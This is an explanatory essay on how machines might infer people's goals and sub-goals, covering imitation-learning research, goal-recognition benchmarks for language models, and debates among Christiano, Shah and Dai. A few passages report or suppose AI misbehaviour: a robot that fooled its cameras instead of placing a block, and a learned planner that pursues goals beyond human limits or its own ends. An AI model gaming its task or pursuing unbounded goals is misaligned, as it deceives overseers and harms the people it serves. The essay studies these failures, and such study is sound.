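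Christiano replied in the comments on Arbital by proposing to treat such difficulties as learning problems and test how hard each one is. For example, if people rejected plans with huge side effects, the machine could learn to avoid such plans. He added that this approach turns vague philosophical issues into precise technical ones, and that hand-written solutions have tended to do worse than learned ones. He wanted researchers to concentrate on whatever learning can't handle, because learning systems will improve.

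Yudkowsky feared that experiments would not settle the question in time, because Christiano could expect greater predictive power to fix any failures in small systems, and Yudkowsky himself could doubt any success on tests that resembled the training. He also thought it dangerous to rely on a system that nobody understands, however well it scores, though he didn't oppose trying both approaches in parallel.

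Christiano passed on a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn that supports both positions. A robot was supposed to put a block into a slot, but it held the block where it only looked to the robot's cameras as if it were in the slot. Christiano thought the researchers had fixed this by giving the robot its joint positions. So an experiment exposed the problem and a small change solved it, as he would expect. But the researchers could see where the block was, and Yudkowsky was worried about mistakes that nobody can see until they matter.

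Much therefore depends on whether people can check the answer. Christiano felt "hopeless" about showing a machine some burritos and trusting it to extend the concept to new cases as people intended. He was more optimistic if people had a procedure that would identify a burrito given enough time, because the machine would then only have to avoid mistakes about the procedure's verdict. People can often check a guess about a sub-goal in this way, for example by offering the person the key.

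### Copying an action without its reason

Suppose an engineer trains a neural network to drive by imitating a person, using images that show both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the braking from the light, so it may never learn to detect pedestrians. When it drives the car itself, it doesn't start braking, because the light it relies on comes on only after the brake is pressed. A network trained on images without the dashboard drives better, although it has less information.

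The example comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). *Causal confusion* means relying on something that accompanies an action instead of what causes it. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. The useful quantity is P(brake | do(light on)), the probability that the driver would brake if somebody else switched the light on. If the driver brakes in 5% of moments, that probability is about 0.05, because the light doesn't affect whether they brake.

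A person's previous action can mislead a learner in the same way. Suppose a recording of the person in the hall lasts 100 turns. They stand still for 46 turns, take three steps to the drawer and five to the workshop, and then stand still for another 46. A learner that always predicts a repeat of the previous action is right about 96 of the 99 actions after the first, or 97%. When it has to act for itself, it starts by standing still and so never moves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

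De Haan and colleagues produced the problem deliberately in several simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained two groups of learners on the same demonstrations, but showed only one group the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both groups learned to predict the demonstrator's actions in new recordings almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the learners that didn't see the previous action approached the demonstrator's score, while those that did needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In *Pong*, the learner that saw the previous action made better predictions but played worse.

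Wang and colleagues trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, some with information about the car's recent path and some without it.

| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot, but the network that predicted less well drove better on all three measures. This is the sort of result Yudkowsky feared, since a test on similar recordings would have picked the worse driver. It also gives Christiano some support, because letting the networks drive in a simulator revealed the problem without hurting anybody.

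To find the real causes of the expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues train a single network that can work with any selection of its inputs. Twenty inputs allow 2^20, or about a million, selections. The researchers then either ask the expert what to do in situations where the selections lead to different actions, or try out selections and compare the resulting rewards. Both methods add information that the recordings lack.

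Later methods are meant to do this with less effort. The 2020 copycat paper targets only the previous action and learns from recordings alone. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the learner's starting situation and uses the results to hide confusing inputs, without asking the expert further questions. Its experiments cover only two simple control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look, and improves on an earlier method that hides whole objects at random during training.

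The problem persists. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which will work until someone moves one without the other.

Even a learner that finds the right cause of a person's behaviour may not learn the person's goal. A network trained on recordings of drivers that brakes for pedestrians has learned what the drivers were responding to. If the brakes fail, it may keep pressing the brake pedal, because nobody in the recordings did anything else. An observer who understands that the drivers want to avoid hitting people can work out that the car should swerve.

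Learning a reward function instead of copying actions does not prevent this confusion either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which programs learned rewards from comparisons between recordings. The programs misidentified the true reward even with large numbers of comparisons. Demonstrations designed to teach helped them learn from fewer examples, but no method of collecting preferences in the study avoided the problem.

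### When the learner can't match the person

An exact copy of a person is appealing because it never does anything the person wouldn't do. Christiano explained in Arbital's *Against mimicry* why this is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in about three seconds in 95% of attempts, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. A robot that has to imitate them needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail exactly as the person does.

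If the robot always stacks the blocks slowly, it never does the same thing as the person. If it always fails, it matches them in 5% of attempts. By this measure, the best imitation is to fail every time. A standard measure of the difference between two patterns of behaviour gives the same answer:

D = Σ r(x) log(r(x) / p(x)),

where r(x) and p(x) are the probabilities that the robot and the person produce outcome x. A robot that ever succeeds slowly has an infinite D, because the person never does that. One that always fails has a D of log 20, or about 3.

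We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never demonstrates. To choose slow stacking over exactly copying the person's failure, the robot needs some information about what the person was trying to do.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* applies the point to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Christiano notes that the algorithm imitates the expert even though it uses a reward function. In his example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't manage. The algorithm looks for features that distinguish the person from the learner, so it may pick the star. The learner then spends its time trying to get stars and scores few points, although it could have scored as well as the person in other ways.

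Christiano's remedy was for the person to adapt to the machine. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a person called Hugh and a machine called Arthur perform the same task, and a second machine, Eva, guesses which performance is whose. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur while still completing the task. With the blocks, Eva would first notice that only Hugh finishes in three seconds, so Hugh would slow down to ten. Arthur could then match him by stacking the blocks slowly. Arthur could no longer pass for Hugh by failing, because Hugh always succeeds and Christiano assumes that Eva can recognise success.

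The method works only if Hugh and Arthur can do the task in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, neither can pass for the other, even though both can cross the room. Hugh also needs to understand what Eva is responding to, and Christiano expected Hugh to often need help from other AI systems. In the video game, Hugh might find out that Eva is looking for stars and stop collecting them.

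Arthur can succeed at this game without knowing anything about the task. Hugh keeps the purpose in mind and chooses a way of achieving it that Arthur can copy. Christiano saw this as a safety advantage because neither machine tries to bring about any outcome outside the game. But the approach avoids the problem of inferring sub-goals, just as marking them by hand does. Christiano also thought it sensible to fall back on maximisation, for example with IRL, and considered this the only response that researchers really understood at the time.

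### Learning a planner that is slightly wrong

To imitate human decisions well, a learner may have to reconstruct the planning behind them, which seems to be what an observer of sub-goals wants. In the 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger argued that this can be dangerous because the learner is unlikely to recover exactly the right planner. A person may plan only a certain distance ahead, or may want only so much of something, while the learner infers a planner without those limits. For example, the person in the hall wants the key only until the shelf is up, but a planner without limits might keep it for ever in case another shelf needs putting up.

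Krueger was very unsure how much this matters. He acknowledged that small errors of imitation might be harmless, and that engineers could choose a type of model that can't plan. He also noted that the person may know things the learner doesn't, in which case the learner's solution could look very different from the person's planning.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to a more specific version of the argument. It holds that a learner that favours simple explanations will adopt "achieve X in the best possible way" because this is simpler than "achieve X as a person would". They answer that a learner capable of optimal planning should also be able to learn that people don't plan optimally. It has to explain all its data, and an explanation in which people behave like people in most contexts but like perfect optimisers in a few would be clumsy.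 If a small change would turn the wrong planner into the correct one, training should make that change, because it improves the predictions.

This is convincing where the two planners would act differently in the recorded situations. A simple calculation shows how many such situations a learner might need. Suppose the correct planner, which has the person's limits, takes 20 more bits to describe than the planner without them, and each extra bit halves the prior probability. The planner without limits then starts about a million times as probable. Suppose also that in each situation where the limits matter, the person's action is five times as probable under the correct planner as under the other. After five such situations, the wrong planner is still about 340 times as probable as the correct one. After ten, the correct planner is about 9 times as probable as the wrong one.

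Situations in which both planners would act the same provide no evidence, even if there are millions of them. If the recordings never show what people do with far more time, money or power than usual, the learner may have no evidence of where their ambitions stop. Krueger's worry therefore still applies to situations unlike any in the training data, which is also where Yudkowsky expected tests to be least informative.

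Cohen and Hutter also discuss Yudkowsky's argument that a system that simulates people's means–end reasoning contains a means–end reasoner, which may start to pursue its own ends. They reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects, and that it only returns a plan, which something else would have to carry out. An imitator could therefore give the routine the goal of putting up a shelf and use the plan to predict that the person will walk to the drawer, without wanting a shelf itself.

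### Language models and lists of goals

Language models are a large test of these arguments because they have learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including many explanations of why people do things. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models could infer goals from actions without any examples. The tests used four standard planning domains: stacking blocks, a small campus, deliveries by truck, and robots moving loads at a dock. Each model received a formal description of what every action requires and changes, the starting situation, a list of possible goals, and some or all of the actions taken. It then had to give each goal a probability.

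They compared the models with a program based on *landmarks*, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. Taking the key is a landmark for getting the drill from the locked workshop, but not for making tea. The program scores each goal by the proportion of its landmarks that have already occurred. This method can mistake a means for an end. If the landmarks for getting the drill are taking the key, unlocking the door and taking the drill, someone who has just taken the key has completed a third of them, but has completed every landmark for getting the key itself. The program therefore gives getting the key a higher score than getting the drill, even if the person only took the key to get the drill.

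An answer counted as correct if the true goal was the most probable or tied for first. Precision gives less credit for ties, so a correct answer that names four goals scores 0.25.

| System | Correct, 10% of actions shown | Correct, 50% shown | Correct, all shown | Precision, all shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% | 66% |
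| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% | 24% |

GPT-OSS, a fairly small model that anyone can download, did much better than GPT-5.4, the strongest OpenAI model at the time. With 10% of the actions, it beat the landmark program because it named almost five goals on average, but its precision was lower, at 28% compared with 39%. With all the actions, it usually narrowed its answer to the right goal.

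Gusmão and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to how well they combine evidence, but the amount of reasoning may also explain some of them. GPT-OSS produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200. The researchers asked the models to give the probabilities before any explanation, so a model that didn't reason beforehand had to answer almost immediately. They leave open whether asking for the reasoning first would help. Qwen's scores are even harder to interpret because it often returned no answer or one in the wrong format.

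GPT-4o learned something from the actions, but very little compared with the landmark program. Its accuracy was the same with 10% of the actions as with all of them, so the researchers conclude that it relied on what it already knew about the domains and failed to use the evidence. That slightly overstates the case, because the average number of goals it named fell from about four to about two, and dropping goals at random would have halved its accuracy. Its explanations were also a poor guide to its answers. In one problem, it wrote that no goal on the list mentioned a certain block, when several did.

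Some of the errors may be due to how the task was presented. The recordings given to the models had actions missing, but the instructions didn't mention the gaps. GPT-5.4 often inferred that other actions must have happened in between. In one case Qwen called the sequence impossible and stopped, and GPT-OSS once gave all the goals the same probability for a similar reason. A human observer who looked away for a moment would not conclude that what they saw was impossible.

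### Working out what a computer user wants

People using software provide a more natural test, since they change their minds, make mistakes and don't choose from a list of goals. *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 54 novices doing open-ended tasks in ten programs, including Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel, in 120 recordings totalling 67.5 hours. The participants described what they were doing as they worked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned these descriptions into short statements of intent, such as making a progress bar, and wrote three wrong alternatives for each. The researchers checked the resulting multiple-choice questions and kept about 1,300.

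Eight models received 32 still images from each segment, without sound, and had to choose the right intent from four options. For the stricter score in the table, a model must choose the right answer over each of the three wrong ones in separate comparisons.

| Model | Four options | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 71% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 57% |
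| InternVideo2.5-8B | 44% | 28% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 12.5% |

The better models clearly inferred something about what the users wanted, and the models generally did better when they were shown more of a segment. But 71% is hard to judge without a human score for the same silent images, and some of the intentions may be impossible to infer from the screen. Multiple choice also makes the task easier than it would be for an assistant, which would have to generate the possible intentions itself.

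The models were worse at recognising when something had gone wrong. Yang and colleagues also had the models sort segments into nine kinds of behaviour, such as planning, exploring, frustration and debugging. The best model got 45% right. The most common error was to label frustration or debugging as confident action or exploration. Repeated use of the undo command, for example, can mean a user is confused or is carefully refining a design. An observer who mistakes confusion for refinement will look for a goal that explains the confused actions.

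Models were much better at helping when they were told the user's intent. When they had to choose the most useful kind of help from four options, the best score was 55% with the images alone and 83% with the behaviour and intent supplied. One of the weakest models improved from 24% to 74%. Part of this gain may come from the wording of the questions, since telling a model that the user wants to align some objects makes help with alignment an obvious choice.

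*Act2Intention* (2026) extends this kind of test to phones, with 72,511 intentions and over 700,000 actions in 52 apps, or nearly ten actions per intention. It combines collected data with generated data that was then validated. The dataset is much larger than *GUIDE*, but generated intentions may be tidier than those of real users, who abandon messages halfway through and open the wrong app.

### Familiar goals and unfamiliar rules

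People have written many guides to PowerPoint and explanations of stacking blocks, so a model can guess what somebody is doing from its similarity to something in its training data, without working out what the actions will lead to. This works well in ordinary life, where most people who open a key drawer want a key, but it fails when the goal or the rules are new.

Researchers can test for this by replacing familiar names with made-up ones. In a renamed version of the locked house, a person goes to the norp and picks up a flig. The researchers tell the observer that nobody can enter the drell without a flig, and that the drell contains a wumple. An observer who reasons from consequences can still infer that the person may want the wumple, but one who relies on what people usually do with fligs has no past behaviour to draw on. The landmark program's answers wouldn't change, because it uses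 only the descriptions of the actions.

Gusmão and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models became much worse at making plans when researchers disguised the names in this way. More recent models nearly match classical planning programs on familiar versions of the problems, but their performance still drops substantially on disguised versions. Gusmão and colleagues have not yet run this test on goal recognition, so we don't know whether GPT-OSS would keep its 97%.

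Their results do contain some evidence about reasoning from consequences. When a model is given every action, it can apply them one by one and check which goal the final situation satisfies, without guessing what the person might do next. GPT-5.4 still missed the goal in about a fifth of these problems. In one, it worked out an entirely wrong stack of ten blocks. In the dock problems, where a complete plan averages 52 actions, it was right only 54% of the time, compared with 93% for both GPT-OSS and the landmark program. Its errors there seem to come more from losing track of what the actions did than from misunderstanding what people want.

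The GPT-OSS result shows that a language model can track long sequences of this kind, at least with familiar names and enough reasoning. GPT-5.4's failures therefore don't establish a limit on language models in general, and stronger models have appeared since these tests. But tests with familiar names can't show which method a successful model is using. *GUIDE* can't show this either, because a model might recognise a half-finished progress bar without following what the user did to make it.

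### Checking a model's guesses

Instead of relying on a language model for the whole inference, researchers can use it to propose explanations and let another procedure compare them. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, a robot planner did the comparing. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, use Bayesian inverse planning to answer questions about people's goals, beliefs and other mental states. Their program

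1. extracts the situations, actions and statements from a story or from a description of a video;
2. decides which hidden causes to consider, such as a goal or a belief;
3. asks a language model for a few possible values of each, and drops the implausible ones;
4. asks the language model how probable each step would be, for example how likely someone with this goal and belief would be to take this action;
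5. combines the answers using Bayes' rule.

If the result is too uncertain, the program adds another hidden cause or includes an earlier moment. It scores each version by

U = −H − α × (number of hidden causes),

where H measures uncertainty about the answer and α sets the penalty for complexity. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she then starts to arrange them. The program has to decide whether she thinks they are still fresh. Its first version ignores her actions and gives a probability of 0.5, so H is 0.693. With a complexity penalty of 0.04, U is −0.733. The program then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and her decision to use the roses. If this raised the probability to 0.97 and the penalty to 0.06, U would rise to about −0.19. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet and knows that the roses are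 damaged would be unlikely to use them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the program on five sets of questions, with GPT-4o as its language model.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | *AutoToM* |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0% | 88.3% |
| BigToM | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0% | 75.5% |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0% | 72.5% |
| Average | 63.4% | 80.9% |

The gain was largest in MMToM-QA, which combines video and text and has especially long descriptions. It was smallest in BigToM, where GPT-4o already did well. Since both columns use the same language model, the improvement must come from how the program divides up the problem and combines the answers. When the researchers specified the hidden causes themselves, the average rose only to 82.7%, so the program chose them nearly as well as the researchers did. BIP-ALM, an earlier hybrid with a fixed set of hidden causes, scored 76.7% on MMToM-QA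 but 33.9% on MuMA-ToM.

The program also did better when it selected the relevant moments. It missed important details when it used only the latest moment, and irrelevant moments worsened its results when it used every moment. Dropping implausible hypotheses had little effect on accuracy, but keeping them took 53% more tokens.

These tests cover beliefs as well as goals, and the comparison has no human scores. GPT-4o is an old model, so the results don't show how much a newer one would gain. Zhang and colleagues report that the program sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or omits an important hidden cause. The program's measure U doesn't detect these errors, because it rewards a confident answer, right or wrong.

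The check is also less independent than the one in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, where the planner calculated how much effort each movement would take. In *AutoToM*, the language model both suggests the goals and estimates how well the actions fit them. If the model strongly associates drawers with batteries, it may wrongly suggest that the person in the hall wants batteries, and also overestimate how likely someone who wants them is to walk to that drawer. Even when applied correctly, Bayes' rule would combine the two errors and give the wrong goal a higher probability.

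## Can a machine learn sub-goals without knowing what they are for?

A machine may learn that people at a key drawer want a key without learning that keys open locks. It will usually offer the right help, but when the workshop is already unlocked, it may still fetch a key that nobody needs. Such failures are a problem for narrow value learning, Christiano's proposal that a machine should learn what a person is pursuing now without trying to learn their final goals.

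In 2019, Rohin Shah included Christiano's essay in a series of posts on value learning. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about AI safety, asked how a machine that doesn't know what a sub-goal is for could tell when the sub-goal no longer matters. Shah defended narrow learning but asked Dai to treat most of his answers as speculation about what such systems might do.

### When dollars buy nothing

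Dai pointed out that he would stop valuing US dollars if he couldn't buy things with them, and asked how a learner would detect this change. Shah answered that by default it wouldn't. He said that somebody has to do extra work to keep the learner up to date, and that he knew of no research on how to do it.

The mistake could be expensive. Suppose a learner has watched someone buy and sell things, and has recorded that they value their bicycle as much as $200. The dollar then loses 99% of its value, and a buyer offers $20,000 for the bicycle. According to the learner's records, that is worth a hundred bicycles, so it sells the bicycle, and then the stove and the winter coats for the same reason. The further the dollar falls, the more dollars buyers offer, and the more each sale is worth by those records. Dai himself said that a machine might sell all its owner's other possessions for dollars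 unless the owner saw the problem coming and supplied new data in time.

The figure of $200 was correct when the learner recorded it, but the record leaves out that the owner valued dollars for what they could buy. Dai compared this sort of learning to memorising a big multiplication table as a series of unconnected facts. Someone who has only memorised the products up to 12 × 12 can't work out 13 × 7, while someone who understands multiplication can rebuild the table and extend it.

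A more capable learner might acquire a general concept of a resource, and so recognise resources in surroundings it has never seen. Shah had in mind something closer to this, a learner with roughly human abilities. Dai replied that people have an advantage because they generally have a fairly good idea of what others ultimately want, and use this to infer what somebody wants now. He doubted that a machine could judge how much different resources are worth in a new situation without at least a rough idea of what people will ultimately use them for.

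The dollar case supports Dai here. If someone knows that their neighbour saves dollars to buy groceries, and hears that the shops have stopped taking dollars, they can predict that the neighbour will stop saving them without first seeing the neighbour turn one down.

### How far Shah's answers go

Shah agreed that a narrow learner would need some idea of final goals. It could at least predict that people don't want to die, and that they probably want conscious life to continue and prefer happiness to suffering. It could use these predictions to interpret people's present aims without being able to turn the predictions into a function to maximise. Dai compared such a machine to a human assistant, who understands what the boss ultimately wants but doesn't try to maximise it directly. He suggested that Shah was describing an algorithm for *corrigibility*, roughly a disposition to accept and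 support human correction. Shah liked this better than any earlier description of his view, though it still felt slightly wrong to him.

Even rough knowledge of what its owner wants would keep a machine from the worst mistakes with dollars. If it knows that the owner wants to eat and keep warm, and knows what money does, it can work out that worthless dollars help with neither. It doesn't need to know how the owner would weigh a warm house against a long holiday, though it would need finer knowledge to decide whether to trade the bicycle for firewood or medicine. So on Shah's answer, a machine can't learn sub-goals in isolation, but it may still be able to learn them without a complete account of what the person wants.

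Dai asked why the machine shouldn't then learn the final goals too. Shah didn't object, as long as the machine allowed for people not yet knowing their own final goals, but he saw philosophical difficulties in learning all of them exactly. How exact the machine's estimate has to be depends on how the machine uses it. Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, an announcement for a Cambridge reading group on Shah's series, describes learning all of human values as almost the only solution for anyone who thinks of AI as pursuing long-term goals. A machine that maximises its estimate of somebody's final goals carries every error in the estimate into its plans, but it can manage with a vague estimate if it uses it only to notice when a sub-goal has lapsed.

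Shah also expected the learner to get more data from its user, and thought it could plausibly work out when it needed more. Dai asked what it should do in the meantime if the user was asleep. Shah replied that he was imagining slight shifts in people's priorities. These would cause growing errors if the machine never caught up, he said, but they could wait until morning. Waiting is reasonable with ordinary inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, a learner whose records are six months old overvalues the dollar by about 1.5%. But if the currency collapses overnight, the learner may have sold the stove for almost nothing before the user wakes up.

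The learner must also notice that something has changed. An offer of $20,000 for a bicycle is unusual enough to prompt a question, although a learner that asks about unusual offers would also ask about every real bargain. Other changes produce nothing unusual for it to notice. If the owner was saving dollars for a trip and has just cancelled it, prices are the same as yesterday, so a learner that never knew about the trip has no reason to ask whether its owner still wants to save.

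When the machine is unsure, Shah wanted it to preserve *option value*, the benefit of being able to choose later. Suppose it values the bicycle at 1, and the dollars on offer at 1.5 if they still buy things and 0 if they don't. It thinks there is a 90% chance that they do.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Sell the bicycle tonight | 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 |
| Keep the bicycle for good | 1 |
| Keep it tonight, ask in the morning, then decide | 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.45 |

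Asking in the morning is best unless the delay costs more than 0.10. But a learner that is certain about the dollar has nothing to gain by asking, so it sells. A learner that counts only what its owner will have by midnight also sells, because 1.35 is more than 1. Shah acknowledged this second difficulty, saying that over a short enough period it could be better to bet on the most likely goal. He hoped that narrow learners would also learn long-term sub-goals, such as acquiring resources to influence the future, and that these would give them a reason to keep options open.

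Dai worried that option value is itself a complicated sub-goal. Someone who knows the final goals can work out which options are worth keeping, but a learner without them has to memorise what people usually do. Dollars are an awkward example for Shah because people often hold cash to keep their options open, and a machine that had learned to hold cash when in doubt would sell the bicycle.

People can also have sub-goals that would close off their own options. Christiano had hoped that a machine could use what it learned about people's short-term preferences to help them deliberate with fewer errors. Dai imagined someone who wants to make themselves 100% certain that God exists before they think any further. They can't, so they keep thinking and eventually realise that such certainty would have been a bad idea. A machine that could make them certain would have served a sincere sub-goal, but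 it would also have stopped them from ever reconsidering it.

Dai wanted a mathematical theory of how to learn instrumental values, but Shah knew of none. Shah was interested in adapting *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a model in which a person and a machine both work towards the person's reward, which the machine has to learn. In his version, the reward would change over time for reasons outside the model. He thought this was clearly wrong as a description of people and expected it to break down once the machine could predict the changes, but thought it might still be instructive. His version doesn't fit the dollar case well, because the owner wants groceries as much as ever and only the connection between dollars and groceries has changed. A theory of lapsed sub-goals has to represent that connection.

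### Inferring one value from another

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes a way to do this. He notes that people never get to show most of what they value. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had to run away from one. A machine that learns from behaviour must predict such values from the few it has seen, which he calls the *value generalization problem*. Statistics can help where there are precedents, as when Spotify recommends a band that a listener has never heard, but he expects them to be unreliable for highly personal situations and useless for things that have never happened.

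People nevertheless make predictions of this kind easily. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, wants no scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten the cousin's health, which the cousin presumably values. He concludes that an observer can infer values from other values, much as inverse planning infers them from actions. An ordinary utility function leaves out the connection between values, and Dai compares it to a multiplication table that lists the products without the rule for calculating them. For example, the function can represent how much Miriam values being vaccinated and how much she values not having the flu, but not that she values the vaccination because it helps prevent flu.

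In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome o is what the person cares about in o itself, r(o), plus the difference they expect o to make to other outcomes x₁ to xₙ:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

In a simple version, the impact on one outcome x is

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(¬x) P(¬x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x) P(¬x | ¬o)].

Here ¬ means "not", and P is the person's own estimate of how likely something is. The first bracket is the expected value with o, and the second is the expected value without it. (For a fuller version, de Font-Reaulx replaces these probabilities with ones that reflect only what o causes. Otherwise, anything that merely tends to accompany vaccination would count towards its value.)

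Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She thinks her risk is 30% without the vaccine and 10% with it. The expected value is −30 without the vaccine and −10 with it, so the vaccine's impact is 20. If the injection itself has a value of −2, being vaccinated is worth 18 to her. If she learns that she is already immune, the vaccine no longer changes her risk, and its value falls to −2. An observer who knows how she feels about the flu and what she believes about the vaccine can predict both results without ever having seen her accept or refuse a vaccine.

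The inference also works from the means to the end. If an observer sees Miriam get the injection and assumes she does so only to avoid the flu, then a 20-point reduction in risk must be worth more than 2 to her, so avoiding the flu must be worth more than 10. A new nasal spray that would cut her remaining risk from 10% to 5% should then be worth more than 0.5 to her, even if she has never heard of it. De Font-Reaulx thinks ordinary IRL misses this prediction. An IRL program might assign reward to being vaccinated, which treats a means as an end, and so fail to predict that Miriam would be interested in the spray.

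The same calculation applies to Dai's dollars. Suppose getting through the winter warm is worth 100 to the bicycle's owner and being cold is worth 0. Savings raise the owner's chance of affording enough fuel from 45% to 95%, so they are worth 50. Once dollars buy nothing, the chance stays at 45% with or without savings, so they are worth 0. If the owner could then exchange the bicycle for firewood and raise the chance to 65%, the bicycle would be worth 20 as a source of heat. A machine with this model would keep the bicycle without needing a new demonstration.

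The formula, however, uses the owner's probabilities. An owner who is asleep when the dollar collapses still believes that their savings will pay for fuel, so the formula still gives the savings a value of 50. To protect the owner, the machine has to act on its own, better information about the currency, and so do something the owner would not currently choose. De Font-Reaulx leaves open when a machine should do this. He asks whether an AI should help a person to smoke if they smoke only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. The dollar case seems easier, because most people would be grateful to a machine that kept their bicycle. But a machine that corrects every false belief it finds behind someone's sub-goals begins to resemble Christiano's ambitious learner.

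The simple formula also fails on longer chains, where it most overvalues the sub-goals furthest from what the person wants. Suppose the key is certain to provide the drill, the drill is certain to provide the shelf, and the person can't get the drill without the key or the shelf without the drill. The shelf is worth 100 and having no shelf is worth 0. The formula values having the drill and lacking it by comparison with each other, so having it is worth 100 and lacking it is worth −100. The key then makes a difference of 100 − (−100), or 200, which is twice the value of the shelf. Each further link would double the figure again. Giving the absence of a drill a value of 0 removes the error in this example, so the fault lies more in how the formula values the absence of a sub-goal than in the idea behind it.

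Knowing a person's means also leaves their end ambiguous. Miriam may get the injection because her employer requires it, in which case the nasal spray could be worth nothing to her. If an observer misreads her reason, the mistake will affect every value they derive from it.

De Font-Reaulx's paper offers an argument but no program or experiment. He cites a large body of neuroscience as evidence that people work out expected values from a more basic kind of value. This evidence supports his claim about the structure of values, but not the claim that a machine could recover that structure from a few observations. The scorpion example is also an easy case, since nearly everyone wants to stay healthy. De Font-Reaulx denies that human values are irreducibly complex, yet his list of things people value includes the preservation of the tiger and Liverpool scoring. If someone cares about tigers for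 their own sake, a machine can't predict that value by working out what serves the person's other goals, so it has to learn about it in some other way.

### Asking the person

Christiano's essay relied on machines that keep questioning their users as circumstances change. Such questions can help when watching isn't enough. In the earlier model, when the person reaches the key drawer, the observer still can't tell whether they want the drill or only the key. If the observer asks, and people answer such questions correctly 95% of the time, the answer "the drill" raises the probability that they want the drill from 0.5 to 0.95. Seeing the person take three steps back towards the workshop would raise it about as much, but asking gives the observer the answer before the person moves, when there is still time to offer them another drill.

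An observer can also ask about situations that haven't come up, such as whether the person would still want the key if the workshop were open, without having to unlock the workshop.

One answer about what a sub-goal is for can replace many about the sub-goal itself, provided that the machine knows enough about the world to use it. The answer to "Do you still want dollars?" updates a single entry in the list and may be out of date a week later. A machine that asks what the savings are for, and learns that they are for fuel, can work out for itself that they become useless if the fuel merchant stops taking dollars or the owner moves somewhere warm.

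A machine learns less from a correction than from an explanation. If the owner stops it from selling the bicycle, it learns that they object to the sale, but not why. They may want to ride the bicycle, distrust the buyer or have heard about the dollar. The machine could stop selling bicycles but still sell the stove. Corrections also depend on the owner noticing in time, so a sleeping owner's silence is not evidence that they approve.

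Yang and colleagues' tests with computer users suggest that asking users about their intent could help an assistant a lot, since models chose the right help far more often when the researchers supplied the user's behaviour and intent. But the models didn't have to ask for this information, so the tests don't show whether they would ask the right question at a useful moment. The models also often mistook frustration for confident work, so an assistant that waits for signs of trouble before asking may stay silent when the user most needs help.

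People can't always say what their sub-goals are for, either. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz describes Masha, a woman who grew up following Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Her stated values and her feelings are secular, but she still divides her week into Shabbat and the other days, and asks herself whether to have meat or dairy when she plans lunch. Aronowitz argues that Masha's old values survive in the way she divides up her options, and that they affect what she does. Someone who chooses between meat and dairy may end up with a different meal from someone who chooses between spicy and mild.

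If an assistant asked Masha whether separating meat and dairy mattered to her, she would sincerely say no. The assistant also couldn't infer her lunch from her other stated values, because nothing in a secular life makes the separation useful. It would learn more by watching her plan her meals. Her case is a problem for de Font-Reaulx's approach as well as for asking, because his formula takes the outcomes as given and only calculates what each is worth. Aronowitz claims that people also express values in choosing which outcomes to compare.

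Asking a question can change how a person divides up the options. Aronowitz notes that someone may know what jai alai, a ball game, is but never ask themselves whether to play it. An assistant that suggests a game may therefore discover a wish it could not have found by watching, or it may create one. Asking Masha "Meat or dairy?" encourages a distinction she has disowned, while asking "Spicy or mild?" replaces it with the assistant's own. "What would you like for lunch?" lets her choose the distinctions, but the assistant then has to work out from her answer which alternatives she had in mind.
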